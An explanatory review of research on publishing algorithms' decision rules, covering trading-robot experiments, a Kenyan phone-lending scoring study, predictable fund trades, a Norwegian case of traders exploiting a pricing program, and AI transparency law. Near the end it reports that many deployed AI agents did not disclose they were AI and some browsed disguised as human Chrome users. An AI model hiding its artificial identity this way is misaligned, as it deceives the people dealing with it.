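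Participants also took a three-question test of whether they stop to check intuitive answers, similar to the one in the Grim trigger experiment. Among those who answered all three questions correctly, the median error was 38 points with people and 12 with the computers. Among those who got no more than one right, errors did not differ significantly between the two. When trading with other people, the high scorers forecast no better than anyone else. The high scorers may have understood the asset but expected others to misjudge it, in which case forecasting high prices was sensible.

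A person who trades at fundamental value alongside such computers might be copying them, as some of Chen and Takeuchi's bidders copied the sincere robots. Akiyama and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Cason and Friedman, in a different kind of market, in which some robots followed the equilibrium strategy and others didn't. Its results suggested that people responded to the robots rather than copying them.

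### Announcing an arbitrage program

An arbitrage program makes a riskless profit by buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Grossklags and Schmidt used one in the experiment cited earlier as an example of a disclosure comparison. Their six traders could buy and sell shares in five companies, and a bank would always buy or sell a bundle of one share of each for 100 points. The shares' values changed over 12 rounds. In each round, traders first received private, imprecise hints about the latest change and later learned the exact figure.

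The program added up the lowest asks for the five shares. If these were 31, 24, 23, 11 and 9 points, for example, it bought one of each for 98 points and sold the bundle to the bank for 100. When traders' bids added up to more than the bank's price for a bundle, it bought one and sold the shares separately.

The table shows averages over six markets of each kind. Price efficiency is the smaller of a share's price and its fundamental value, divided by the larger. A share worth 20 points scores 1 if it sells for 20 and 0.75 if it sells for 15.

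| | No program | Program present but not mentioned | Program present and announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price efficiency | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Trades between people, per market | 142 | 91 | 93 |
| Trades with the program, per market | – | 17 | 27 |

The program made prices worse when nobody knew about it. The announcement reversed that effect but didn't make prices better than they were without a program. The effect of the announcement was statistically significant, but markets of the same kind differed widely. In one market with the announcement, the program made 105 trades, and in another it made none.

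Grossklags and Schmidt suggest that the program took trades away from people, and that only trades between people carry their private hints into prices. Trades between people fell from 142 to 91, which supports this. They also suggest that people who knew about the program traded more cautiously and closer to fundamental value. That is harder to confirm, because the announcement had no clear effect on how much people traded. People might also read less into each trade once they know that some trades come from a machine.

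The announcement said only that an automated trader was taking part and that it was "informed as well as all human experiment participants" (in translation), without explaining the program's rule. Participants could easily have concluded that the program knew what the shares were worth. But its rule used only prices, so the researchers gave it no information about the companies. Someone who knew the rule would have realised that the program's purchase of a share was not evidence of that share's value.

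Bao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rietz (2005), who did explain an arbitrage program to participants. Traders bought and sold a green asset and a blue one. At the end of each period, a ball drawn from a bag of 14 green and six blue balls determined which asset paid 50 cents, so the green asset was worth 35 cents on average and the blue one 15. Traders could exchange one green and one blue asset together for 50 cents at any time, and the program acted whenever the bids or asks for the two made such an exchange profitable.

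Prices were usually too high without the program. They fell when it was present, but the blue asset sold for more than 15 cents and the green one for less than 35. These prices could last because the program's rule controls only the sum of the two prices, not how traders divide it. If green sells for 30 cents and blue for 20, the pair costs exactly 50 cents and the program does not trade.

Trading also became heavier and more volatile, and people held less balanced portfolios. Knowing the program's rule may have contributed to this. If the lowest ask for blue is 20 cents, a trader who asks 29 cents for green can be sure of an immediate sale, because the program will buy both for 49 cents. But everyone who traded in a market with the program had read about it, so Rietz's experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

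### When the rule is also a lesson

Explaining an arbitrage program to people also teaches them to find arbitrage opportunities, which they seldom notice until somebody points them out. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, ran markets in which traders could have earned money from this knowledge. Up to nine people traded two assets for ten periods. Asset B always paid a dividend 24 points higher than asset A's, so with five dividends to come, B was worth exactly 120 points more.

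Suppose that at this stage one person asks 130 points for A and another bids 260 for B. A bot can buy A and sell B for a gain of 10 points, after allowing for the 120-point difference in dividends. The person who bid 260 could have done better by buying A for 130 and keeping the other 130 in cash, since 120 points of that cash would exactly replace B's extra dividends. Anyone who had read the bot's rule would have had a good chance of seeing this.

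Participants in the markets with bots knew only that an algorithm might be trading and that they wouldn't learn its strategy. The bots brought the two prices much closer to their correct relationship. The discrepancy averaged 32% without a bot, about 18% with a bot that only accepted other traders' offers, and under 10% with one that also posted its own. Only the bot that posted offers brought prices significantly closer to fundamental value.

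People paid for this improvement. On average, the slowest bot took the equivalent of 8% of one trader's starting wealth, and the bot that posted offers took 29%. *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) likewise found that algorithms that posted standing offers increased the total gains from trade, but the increase went to the algorithms. Publishing a bot's rule might help people recover some of that money, though they might do so by copying the bot rather than by responding to it.

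Knowing the rule would help even more clearly when a program gets between a buyer and a seller. Berger and colleagues (2020) ran such a program without announcing it. If the lowest ask was 100 and somebody bid 101, the program bought at 100 and immediately sold to the bidder at 101. A buyer who knew just this rule would bid exactly 100 and save a point.

### Manipulators

Veiga and Vorsatz (2009) programmed a trader to manipulate the price in a market with 12 people. Four of them knew whether an asset would pay a high or a low amount, and the others had to infer this from trading. Shortly after the market opened, the program started buying ten shares, each time bidding slightly more than the best bid. It then sold them before the market closed. Participants knew that a program was trading, but not what it did.

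The program distorted the price only when the asset was worth the low amount, presumably because when it was worth the high amount, pushing the price up moved it toward the asset's true value. The program usually lost money, but in a 2010 follow-up with slightly different rules, it made a profit on average. In the follow-up, the distortion lasted only when the asset's value was low and some traders knew that value for certain.

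In theory, disclosing this program's rule should defeat it. The program buys regardless of the asset's value, so its purchases reveal nothing about that value. A trader who knew the schedule could ignore the early rise, or sell to the program while it was buying and buy back later while it was selling.

Hanson and colleagues (2006) found that people can counter a manipulator they know about, although the manipulators in this experiment were human. Some participants were promised a bonus for distorting the price. Everyone in the market knew these participants were present, what they wanted and which way they would push the price. The other traders quickly corrected it.

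The traders in Hanson and colleagues' experiment knew the manipulators' aim but not their trading rule. The aim was informative enough, because when somebody has a reason to push the price up, a high price is likely to be too high, and traders can respond by selling. Veiga and Vorsatz's participants knew only that an unspecified program was trading, which gave them no such guidance.

The contrast between the two results fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The manipulators were human in one case and automated in the other, the markets also differed, and a human manipulator may give up when others resist. Bao and colleagues, who want trading programs registered with the market's regulator, ask whether people could restore the right price if they knew the rule Veiga and Vorsatz's program followed. Running that program again and explaining its schedule to half of the groups would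 answer the question.

### Algorithms that were announced but absent

In all of these markets, the algorithms' trading affected prices and people's reactions to them. Three groups of researchers tried to measure the effect of the announcement alone by telling people that an algorithm might be present when none was.

Farjam and Kirchkamp asked 12 people who had just traded in a bubble market how they thought a computer would trade there, then made a word cloud from the answers. Everyone in the main experiment saw this cloud and read that the algorithm followed it. One group of 72 was told that their markets contained only people. Another 72 were told that an algorithm might be present, though they too traded only with people. Participants knew that any algorithm's earnings would go to a person who wasn't trading.

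Bubbles were clearly smaller when an algorithm might be trading. Prices also seemed to fluctuate less, but the evidence for this was weaker. After two full markets, only 13 of the 72 people left in doubt guessed that an algorithm had taken part, so a fairly slight suspicion may have been enough to shrink the bubbles.

Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that the information reduced mispricing at 20,000 to 1, which is probably too high. They had only 12 markets in each group. Their statistical model lets markets differ in average price, but not in how strongly their bubbles inflate. A few unusually large bubbles in one group could therefore look like an effect of the information.

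Angerer and colleagues made a similar comparison among their markets without bots. In eight sessions, they told participants that a computerised algorithm might trade and that its strategy would remain secret. In another eight, they didn't mention an algorithm. Prices differed from fundamental value by an average of 32% with the announcement and 43% without it.

Angerer and colleagues report no announcement effect because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the difference is in the same direction as Farjam and Kirchkamp's, and eight sessions per group are too few to rule out a useful reduction. Prices in Angerer and colleagues' markets were also below fundamental value on average, perhaps partly because people could sell assets they didn't own. If expecting algorithms makes people more cautious about paying high prices, it will shrink a bubble but won't raise a price that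 is already too low.

Jacob-Leal and Hanaki (2024), in *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?*, told some participants what kind of algorithm they might meet, although only people traded in these markets. One group read about spoofing, in which an algorithm places a large order to mislead others, cancels it and trades in the opposite direction. Another read about market making, in which an algorithm continually offers both to buy and to sell, which makes trading easier for everyone. A control group read nothing about algorithms.

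In Jacob Leal and Hanaki's 2018 working paper, an earlier version of the article, people who expected an algorithm made first forecasts that were more volatile and further from fundamental value, and they waited longer before placing an order. Bao and colleagues report that prices also strayed further from fundamental value than in the control group, though they don't count this as a clear effect on prices. The results were similar whether participants had read about the spoofer or the market maker.

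### Whether the description explains the differences

These results seem to depend on what participants read. The word cloud was made from the ideas of people like the participants, and Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that people imagine algorithms as rational traders. Jacob-Leal and Hanaki's participants read about real trading practices, including a dishonest one, and became less accurate. Angerer and colleagues described no strategy and found no significant change.

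But the market maker doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation. It was supposed to help other traders, but people who read about it made worse forecasts, much like those who read about the spoofer. The effect of the word cloud itself is also unknown, because both of Farjam and Kirchkamp's groups saw it. Their comparison shows what happened when people thought the trader described in the cloud might be present, but a different description might have had the same effect.

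A better explanation may be that prices improve when a description gives people reason to expect trading near fundamental value. A description of a market maker doesn't do this, because a market maker posts offers on either side of the going price even during a bubble. Reading about a spoofer gives people reason to distrust prices. Akiyama and colleagues' computers traded at exactly the fundamental value, and knowing this improved participants' forecasts. Even Grossklags and Schmidt's result could fit, if participants assumed that the program, which was "informed" like everyone else, knew what the shares were worth.

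This pattern still comes from only a handful of experiments, which differ in many other ways. Farjam and Kirchkamp recruited only men, and Grossklags and Schmidt's program actually traded. A direct test would keep the market and the chance of facing an algorithm the same and vary only one sentence of the instructions. One group would read that the algorithm offers to buy and sell around the latest price, another would read that it buys below fundamental value and sells above it, and a third would read nothing about its strategy.

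Farjam and Kirchkamp also mention that people may get less excited when they think they are playing with a machine. Other experiments have linked excitement to larger bubbles. Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, measured emotions through questionnaires, facial expressions, and sensors for pulse and skin conductance. Their 72 participants traded in markets of eight and knew whether none, four or seven of the traders were artificial. Two of the artificial traders were market makers, and the rest imitated inexperienced people.

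Markets with more artificial traders had larger bubbles even though people's emotions were milder, so calmer people don't guarantee a more stable market. The programs that imitated inexperienced traders may well have inflated prices themselves, which would hide any benefit of people being calmer. The comparison also included only three all-human markets.

People can also produce bubbles when they know that other participants' algorithms may be trading. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, let people in a bubble market trade by hand or through robots they controlled. A robot could post offers around a price its user had chosen, or quickly accept other people's offers. In the version that Bao and colleagues describe, algorithms took part in most trades, yet bubbles were as common as without them. If a user chooses an unreasonable price, the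 robot's offers around it will be unreasonable too, so knowing that such robots exist is little help in predicting prices.

### Pricing against an algorithm

Algorithms also set prices for firms that compete for customers. When these firms all keep their prices high, they cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, studied this as a prisoner's dilemma with three firms. Each firm charged either 100 or 60, and 24 customers bought at the lowest price. If all three firms charged 100, each earned 800. If only one charged 60, it earned 1,440. If two did, they earned 720 each, and if all three did, they earned 480 each. A firm that charged 100 while another charged 60 earned nothing.

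In some markets, an algorithm ran one of the three firms, and a participant who made no decisions received its earnings. The algorithm charged the high price, 100, in the first round. After that, it always charged 100 if both rivals had done so in the previous round, did so with 50% probability if one had, and never did so if neither had.

The 309 participants played three games of at least 20 rounds, with new rivals in each. Some knew whether their market included an algorithm, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance that it did. No one learned the algorithm's rule or its purpose. The table shows how often firms, including the algorithm, charged the high price in rounds 6 to 19 of the last game.

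| | Participants knew whether there was an algorithm | Participants knew there was an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 22% |
| Two people and an algorithm | 38% | 51% |

The algorithm raised prices. The effect was statistically significant among participants who didn't know whether they faced an algorithm, but not among those who knew. The algorithm raised prices partly by giving rivals a way to return to high prices. After undercutting two rivals who both charged 100, participants returned to the high price only 29% of the time, while the algorithm always did.

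Knowing about the algorithm made no significant difference to cooperation. The averages suggest some distrust, since cooperation was lower when people were sure there was an algorithm than when they thought there might be one, and higher when they were sure there was none. A test of Normann and Sternberg's predicted ranking of the four kinds of market was significant, but the ranking also placed both kinds with an algorithm above both kinds without one. The algorithm's own effect could therefore have produced the result, even if the information had no effect.

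Participants who weren't told whether an algorithm was present had to estimate the chance of it at the end. Those who had played only with people said 58% on average, while those who had faced an algorithm said 46%. They apparently took low prices as a sign of an algorithm, although this one was more cooperative than most people. Twenty rounds with an agent can leave people with the wrong idea of its policy, and telling them only that an algorithm is present doesn't correct it.

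The firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals. They could undercut it, and it often still charged 100 in the next round. All three firms would gain if one of them adopted the algorithm, but each would prefer another firm to do it.

Publishing the algorithm's rule wouldn't necessarily make people cooperate more. If the other human competitor always charges 100, a participant who always charges 60 will face an algorithm that charges 100 half the time, and will earn an average of 1,080 a round from the second round on, compared with 800 from cooperating. The algorithm's retaliation alone is too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. If the other person instead responds to the first undercut by charging 60 for good, the participant gains 640 in the round of the undercut relative to cooperating, but loses 200 in the next round and 320 in each one after that, and is worse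 off overall three rounds after the undercut. A participant who knows the algorithm's rule therefore still has to predict the other person to decide what to do.

A published Grim trigger policy would be a stronger deterrent. It would charge 60 in every round after the first undercut, so a participant who kept charging 60 would earn only 720 a round from then on, even if the other person never retaliated. Undercutting from the first round would earn 15,120 points over 20 rounds, compared with 16,000 for steady cooperation. The firms would have good reason to publish such a rule, but their customers could reasonably object to paying 100 instead of 60.

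## Published decision rules in the field

The ideal field evidence would come from a deployed AI agent whose owner disclosed its rule to a random half of the people it dealt with. An experiment with phone users in Kenya comes closest, although its rule was a short formula in an app that researchers had built. The evidence from financial markets is weaker because either everyone could read the rule or a few people worked it out for themselves, so there is no uninformed group to compare with the informed one.

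### A formula for spotting high earners

Lenders in Kenya use data from people's phones to decide who gets a loan, which gives borrowers a reason to change how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls a person made. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

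In the last part of the experiment, some participants read that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) that week if the app guessed that they were high earners. Others also read the formula for the payment. In an example from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, an online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the payment started at 200 shillings and rose by 5 for every 10 calls the person made. It fell by 1 for every 10 texts they sent, and by another 1 for every 10 texts they sent or received in the evening. Participants who saw the formula also had a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn by changing each number. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was intelligent, married or good with technology.

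The first group knew the app's aim, and the second knew its whole rule. The researchers assigned people at random, and nobody who had seen the formula for a challenge later got the same challenge without it. The experiment therefore compares two levels of disclosure among people using their own phones in daily life.

### What it costs to change a habit

Someone who builds an ordinary scoring rule assumes that people will keep behaving as they did before. Björkegren and colleagues instead tried to predict how people would respond to a rule and allow for this when choosing it.

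Suppose a rule pays β cents for each text a person sends, and the person would otherwise send x₀ texts a week. The researchers assume that sending x texts instead costs the person ½c(x − x₀)² in money, effort and inconvenience, so that small changes are cheap and each further change is harder. The person then earns the most, after subtracting this cost, by sending

x = x₀ + β/c

texts. The larger c is, the less the person responds to the payment.

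To estimate c, the researchers first recorded what people did in weeks when their behaviour didn't affect their pay. In other weeks they paid each person for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate. One challenge, for example, paid 12 shillings for every incoming call. The change in behaviour for each extra cent of payment gives 1/c. Responses were roughly proportional to the payment, as the formula requires, though people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards.

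The table shows what these estimates imply for four behaviours, and how much each behaviour paid under the two rules for spotting high earners. A shilling was worth about one US cent.

| Behaviour | Expected weekly change if each one earns a cent | Ordinary rule (cents each) | Adjusted rule (cents each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 29 more | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 27 more | 0.065 | 0 |
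| Text sent or received in the evening | 18 more | 0 | −0.121 |
| Outgoing call | 2 more | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule rewarded calls and penalised texts. By the formula above, its penalty of 0.395 cents should lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, compared with about three fewer under the adjusted rule's smaller penalty.

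If everybody cut their texts by 11, the rule could still rank people correctly, and the researchers could correct the payments by changing the starting amount. Differences in how much people respond are harder to correct. If one person cuts 5 texts and another cuts 20, the second will be classed as richer when they are only better at gaming the rule. The estimates suggest that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

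The adjusted rule takes both problems into account. If y is the payment that would be right for a person, the researchers choose the starting amount α and the rate β to minimise the average of

[y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²

over everyone in the sample, with c varying from person to person. The actual rules used up to three behaviours, so that people could read them on a small screen. In general, this method reduces the weight on behaviours that are easy to change, because differences in people's ability to game the rule distort these the most. It can also do the opposite. If the people who find a behaviour easiest to change are the ones the owner is looking for, their gaming is itself informative, and the method gives that behaviour more weight.

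The owner of an adjusted rule acts as a Stackelberg leader, but firms more often keep their rules secret and retrain them when people's behaviour shifts. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary rule has an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to build it and about 4,200 once people respond to it. Retraining produces a rule that relies on a different behaviour, which people then game, and the process alternates between the two behaviours indefinitely. The adjusted rule has an error of about 7. The researchers chose this example to make gaming matter a great deal. When they simulated retraining with their Kenyan estimates, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

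### What disclosure did to the two rules

The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, averaged over all the challenges. An error is the difference between what the rule paid someone and what it should have paid, given their real characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a reason to change behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Challenge without the formula | 3.78 | 3.71 |
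| Challenge with the formula | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of only 9.3% for the adjusted rule, but they measure it from the error of the undisclosed ordinary rule. Their figure applies to a firm that must disclose its rule and can improve it at the same time. Disclosing the adjusted rule increased its error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret.

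These estimates are fairly imprecise. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 11% to 34% for the first figure and 1% to 18% for the second. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant across all the challenges combined, but not for the high-earner challenge alone. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). The later title fits the results better, since the adjusted rule also lost accuracy when people could read it.

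People who knew only the aim tried to game the rule too, but they often guessed wrong. Those who wanted to pass for high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. With the formula, they made more calls and sent fewer texts. None of these changes was statistically significant for that challenge alone, but the pattern was similar across all the challenges. Without the formula, 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded. With the formula, 75% were, and the share that went significantly in the wrong direction fell from 21% to 4%.

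Disclosure therefore seems to have helped people mainly by correcting their mistakes. In the earlier classifier experiment, an explanation that left out the numbers made people's choices slightly worse. The Kenyan participants, however, had the exact payment for each behaviour and a tool for calculating what they would earn.

The percentages might be quite different for a commercial rule. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income between participants, so even the undisclosed rule made large errors. The same amount of gaming would increase an accurate rule's errors by a larger percentage. Participants also had only a week for each challenge, and people who depend on a lender might put more thought into its rule. But a real lender would probably use many more than three behaviours, which would make its rule harder to follow.

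The adjusted rules contained a programming error until January 2020. The researchers also relied partly on judgement to set the parameter for how much people are expected to differ in their ability to game the rule. They estimate that the median adjusted rule they used achieved 90% of the improvement they would expect from the corrected version, so the experiment may slightly understate what the method can do.

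A firm might not want to spend months paying customers to change their habits before it publishes a rule. Björkegren and colleagues tested a cheaper method by asking 171 people, mostly American online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, a rule based on them reduced the typical error from $3.88 to $3.64 in a simulation of the high-earner challenge with full disclosure, while a rule based on the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. For the challenge that rewarded people for seeming intelligent, the predictions made no real difference.

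### Trading on a public timetable

Some investment funds publish when they will trade. One is the United States Oil Fund, which lets people invest in oil without storing any. It holds futures contracts, which are agreements to buy oil at a set price in a later month. Before its contracts expire, it sells them and buys ones that expire later, which traders call rolling. The fund lists its roll dates on its website, and the size of its holdings is public, so anyone can work out what it is about to buy and sell.

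Economists have made opposite predictions about how others will respond. Admati and Pfleiderer argued in 1991 that a large trader who has no secret information benefits from announcing a trade in advance, which they called sunshine trading. They argued that the announcement attracts people who want to take the other side, so the trader gets a better price. In 2005, Brunnermeier and Pedersen described predatory trading, in which others sell before or alongside a trader who has to sell, then buy back at a lower price.

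The right prediction depends partly on how long a trade affects the price. Suppose oil costs $50 a barrel, every 100 contracts sold lower the price by 10 cents, and a fund has to sell 1,000 contracts at noon. If nobody else trades, the price falls steadily to $49 and the fund gets an average of $49.50.

Now suppose the effect on the price is permanent, and another trader sells 1,000 contracts just before noon at an average of $49.50. The fund starts selling at $49 and gets an average of only $48.50. The other trader then buys back 1,000 contracts, also at an average of $48.50, and makes a dollar a barrel at the fund's expense.

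If prices instead recover within minutes, the trader can do better by helping the fund. The trader sells 200 contracts an hour before the fund does, at an average of $49.90, and the price is back at $50 by noon. The trader then buys 200 contracts while the fund is selling its 1,000. The fund needs other buyers for only 800, so the average price is $49.60. The trader gains 30 cents a barrel, and the fund gets 10 cents a barrel more than it would have without the trader.

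Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, worked out this second case in general. They showed that when prices recover quickly enough, even a single trader who knows about the fund's sale improves the price the fund gets. If several such traders compete, the fund benefits unless all the effects on the price are permanent.

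They then examined the oil fund's 12 monthly rolls between March 2008 and February 2009, using records that identified individual trading accounts. By early 2009 the fund had more than $4.2 billion, and its rolls sometimes made up over 15% of the day's trading. One trader told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was very easy to profit from them.

The records give little support to that description. On roll days, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling was narrower than on other days, more orders were waiting near those prices, and more accounts were offering to trade. The temporary effect of a burst of orders on the price almost disappeared within one minute for the expiring contract and three minutes for the next one. Bessembinder and colleagues found little or no sign of predatory strategies in individual accounts. Many traders did sell before the roll and buy while the fund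 was selling, as in the second example. In the 2016 published version, Bessembinder and colleagues conclude that, in markets that recover quickly, traders supply liquidity to predictable trades instead of exploiting them.

Rolling still cost the fund about 0.25% each time, or 3% a year, because prices moved against it before its rolls. For a $4.2 billion fund, that is roughly $10 million a month. But the fund might have paid as much, or more, if it had kept its dates secret. Bessembinder and colleagues cite research by Henderson, Pearson and Wang, who found that unannounced hedging trades in commodity futures also moved prices substantially. The oil fund's shares had also done much worse than the price of oil. Bessembinder and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the cost of storing oil, which futures prices reflect, though some observers blamed predatory traders.

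The fund's timetable was public throughout, so the study compares roll days with other days, not a published timetable with a secret one. The extra orders on roll days could be a response to the announcement or to the size of the fund's trades once they began. With only 12 rolls, the study could also easily have missed rare episodes of predatory trading. In a 2007 model by Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, traders usually help one another but turn predatory when the potential profit is large enough.

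Other evidence on published timetables is mixed. Some funds follow an index of many commodities, which switches to later contracts on known dates. According to Bessembinder and colleagues, Mou found in 2011 that investors could profit significantly by trading ahead of these dates, which suggests that the funds were paying for their predictability. In 2010, Stoll and Whaley had found little or no effect on prices around similar dates. Mou's result doesn't necessarily contradict the oil fund study, because a trader who sells early and buys from the fund later can profit while improving the fund's price. To tell whether the index funds lost money by announcing the dates, one would need to know what they would have paid otherwise.

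Some fund managers prefer to keep their trading plans secret. When one of Vanguard's emerging-market funds switched to a different index, the company told investors it would keep the exact timing secret to protect the fund from "harmful front-running". According to the theory, secrecy makes sense for trades that permanently change prices, such as those that reveal new information. A routine roll reveals almost nothing, because everyone knows why the fund is trading.

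### A pricing program that traders worked out

People can also learn a rule that nobody has published. The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) considered the case of two day traders who had each noticed a pattern in the prices at which a program run by the broker Timber Hill offered to buy and sell thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The program adjusted its prices after a trade without regard to the number of shares involved. The traders didn't know each other, but both found ways to profit from this.

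Neither trader needed much information. One told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age, that "after acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves". Prosecutors charged the two with 72 instances of market manipulation between November 2007 and March 2008. The traders sometimes lost money, but according to the full judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), one made 243,000 kroner before fees and the other 156,442, an average of about 5,500 kroner per instance.

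A district court gave both men suspended prison sentences in 2010. An appeal court acquitted them the following year, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. The majority agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation, and that the traders had clearly meant to move the price. But they had traded openly and given no false information, other market participants considered such trading acceptable, and the trades had done little harm to the wider market. The majority also thought a firm might reasonably choose a simple program and accept that some people would profit from its predictability, since a better program could cost more than the losses. It was reluctant to criminalise investors for adapting to a program's fixed behaviour. One dissenting judge argued that lawmakers had already written an exception into the ban, and that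 it covered only practices the financial regulator had accepted.

Timber Hill later stopped changing its prices after every trade. The majority counted this in the traders' favour, because their trading had led the firm to remove an inefficiency. The change also fits the theory that the owner of a policy has a reason to replace it once people know it.

The case shows that people outside the laboratory can discover and exploit a program's rule, as participants in experiments often do. It doesn't show how common this is, because the stock exchange's alarms drew attention to these two traders and nobody counted the people who dealt with the same program and noticed nothing. Publishing the rule would probably have attracted more traders, but it might also have led Timber Hill to fix the program before using it.

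Lenders that judge people by their phone data face the same problem. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who worked out one lender's rule over several months and took $30,000 in a day. Ordinary customers also act on their guesses about the rules. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, getting larger digital loans was among the top five reasons people gave for keeping savings in a mobile money account. If they have guessed wrong, their savings won't get them larger loans, and publishing the rule would help them. It would also help fraudsters, though those willing to spend months working out the rule may need the help less.

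### Cars that yield and agents that buy

A self-driving car that always stops for pedestrians follows the "always swerve" policy from the game of chicken. In theory, people who know this should step into the road and make the car wait, but only if they are almost certain that it will stop. Suppose a pedestrian would pay 10 cents to avoid a short wait and considers being hit as bad as losing $1 million. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10 million. Pedestrians therefore need to know how reliable the car's sensors and brakes are, as well as the published rule it is designed to follow.

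People might learn to trust driverless cars without reading anything. Cars with the same software share a policy, so pedestrians can learn about the whole fleet from a few encounters with one car, whereas they learn little about other human drivers from encountering one. A study that compared people's behaviour before and after a company published the rule could therefore find little change because local people already knew it. Comparing cars marked as driverless with unmarked ones would test the effect of disclosing that a car is driverless, rather than the effect of disclosing its policy. A better test would be to publish the rule in some towns and not others before the cars arrived, use the same software everywhere, and record how often people stepped out in front of the cars.

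Purchasing agents would be easier to study, because the stakes are financial and the firm already keeps records. Walmart, whose suppliers can negotiate with a chatbot, could give a random half of them the chatbot's concession schedule and compare the prices the two groups obtained. It would have to keep the chatbot's policy fixed and choose suppliers who were unlikely to share the schedule with one another.

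## What transparency rules require of deployed agents

Current law wouldn't require Walmart to show suppliers its chatbot's concession schedule. In the European Union, a supplier's sales manager would have to be told that the chatbot was an AI system and, under official guidelines, that it was acting for Walmart. Rules that require more disclosure about how software makes decisions either cover other kinds of system, such as those that rank products on a website, or require disclosure to a regulator instead of to the people dealing with the software.

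| Rule | What the owner must disclose | To whom | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That a system is AI | Anyone who deals with it directly | August 2026 |
| California's bot law | That an online account selling something or seeking votes is a bot | People it contacts | July 2019 |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | That an algorithm used personal data to set a price | Shoppers | Late 2025 |
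| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The main parameters of a recommender system | Everyone who uses the platform | February 2024 |
| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | The main parameters of a ranking | Businesses that sell through the platform | July 2020 |
| EU directive on financial markets (MiFID II), Article 17 | Trading strategies, limits and controls | Financial supervisors | January 2018 |

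### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider, the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) simplified other parts of the Act in July, but this requirement still took effect on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market, and it ended on 2 December.

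Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines, unlike the Act, aren't binding, though they should influence how national authorities enforce the Act. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they become applicable only when the Commission formally adopts them in all EU languages.

Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises the EU guidelines' specific advice on agents. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever contact with people is reasonably likely. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Firms that violate the AI Act can be fined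 up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, accepts the notice "I am an AI-powered assistant" but not "I am a digital assistant". A notice in the terms of use isn't enough, and a system must answer clearly when someone asks whether it is AI.

Naming the person or firm behind an agent reveals a little more than identity disclosure does. A supplier who knows that an agent works for the retailer can guess its aim, but not the rule it follows.

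The duty also has gaps. It doesn't apply when a supplier's software deals with the retailer's software and no person takes part. The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The purchasing agent that opens at €8 and adds 20 cents after each refusal could be such a program. If so, its owner might not have to reveal that it is a machine, even though its full policy would be easy to publish.

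State laws in the United States are narrower. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but clearly disclosing that it is a bot satisfies the law. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers that they are talking to a chatbot if a consumer might otherwise reasonably take it for a person. The Utah and Maine laws protect consumers, so they may not help a supplier.

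Firms have a reason not to disclose that an agent is AI where they can avoid it, because people often cooperate less with an agent once they know it is a machine. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) studied public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was AI. Six agents visited websites in a way that resembled a person using Chrome. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent.

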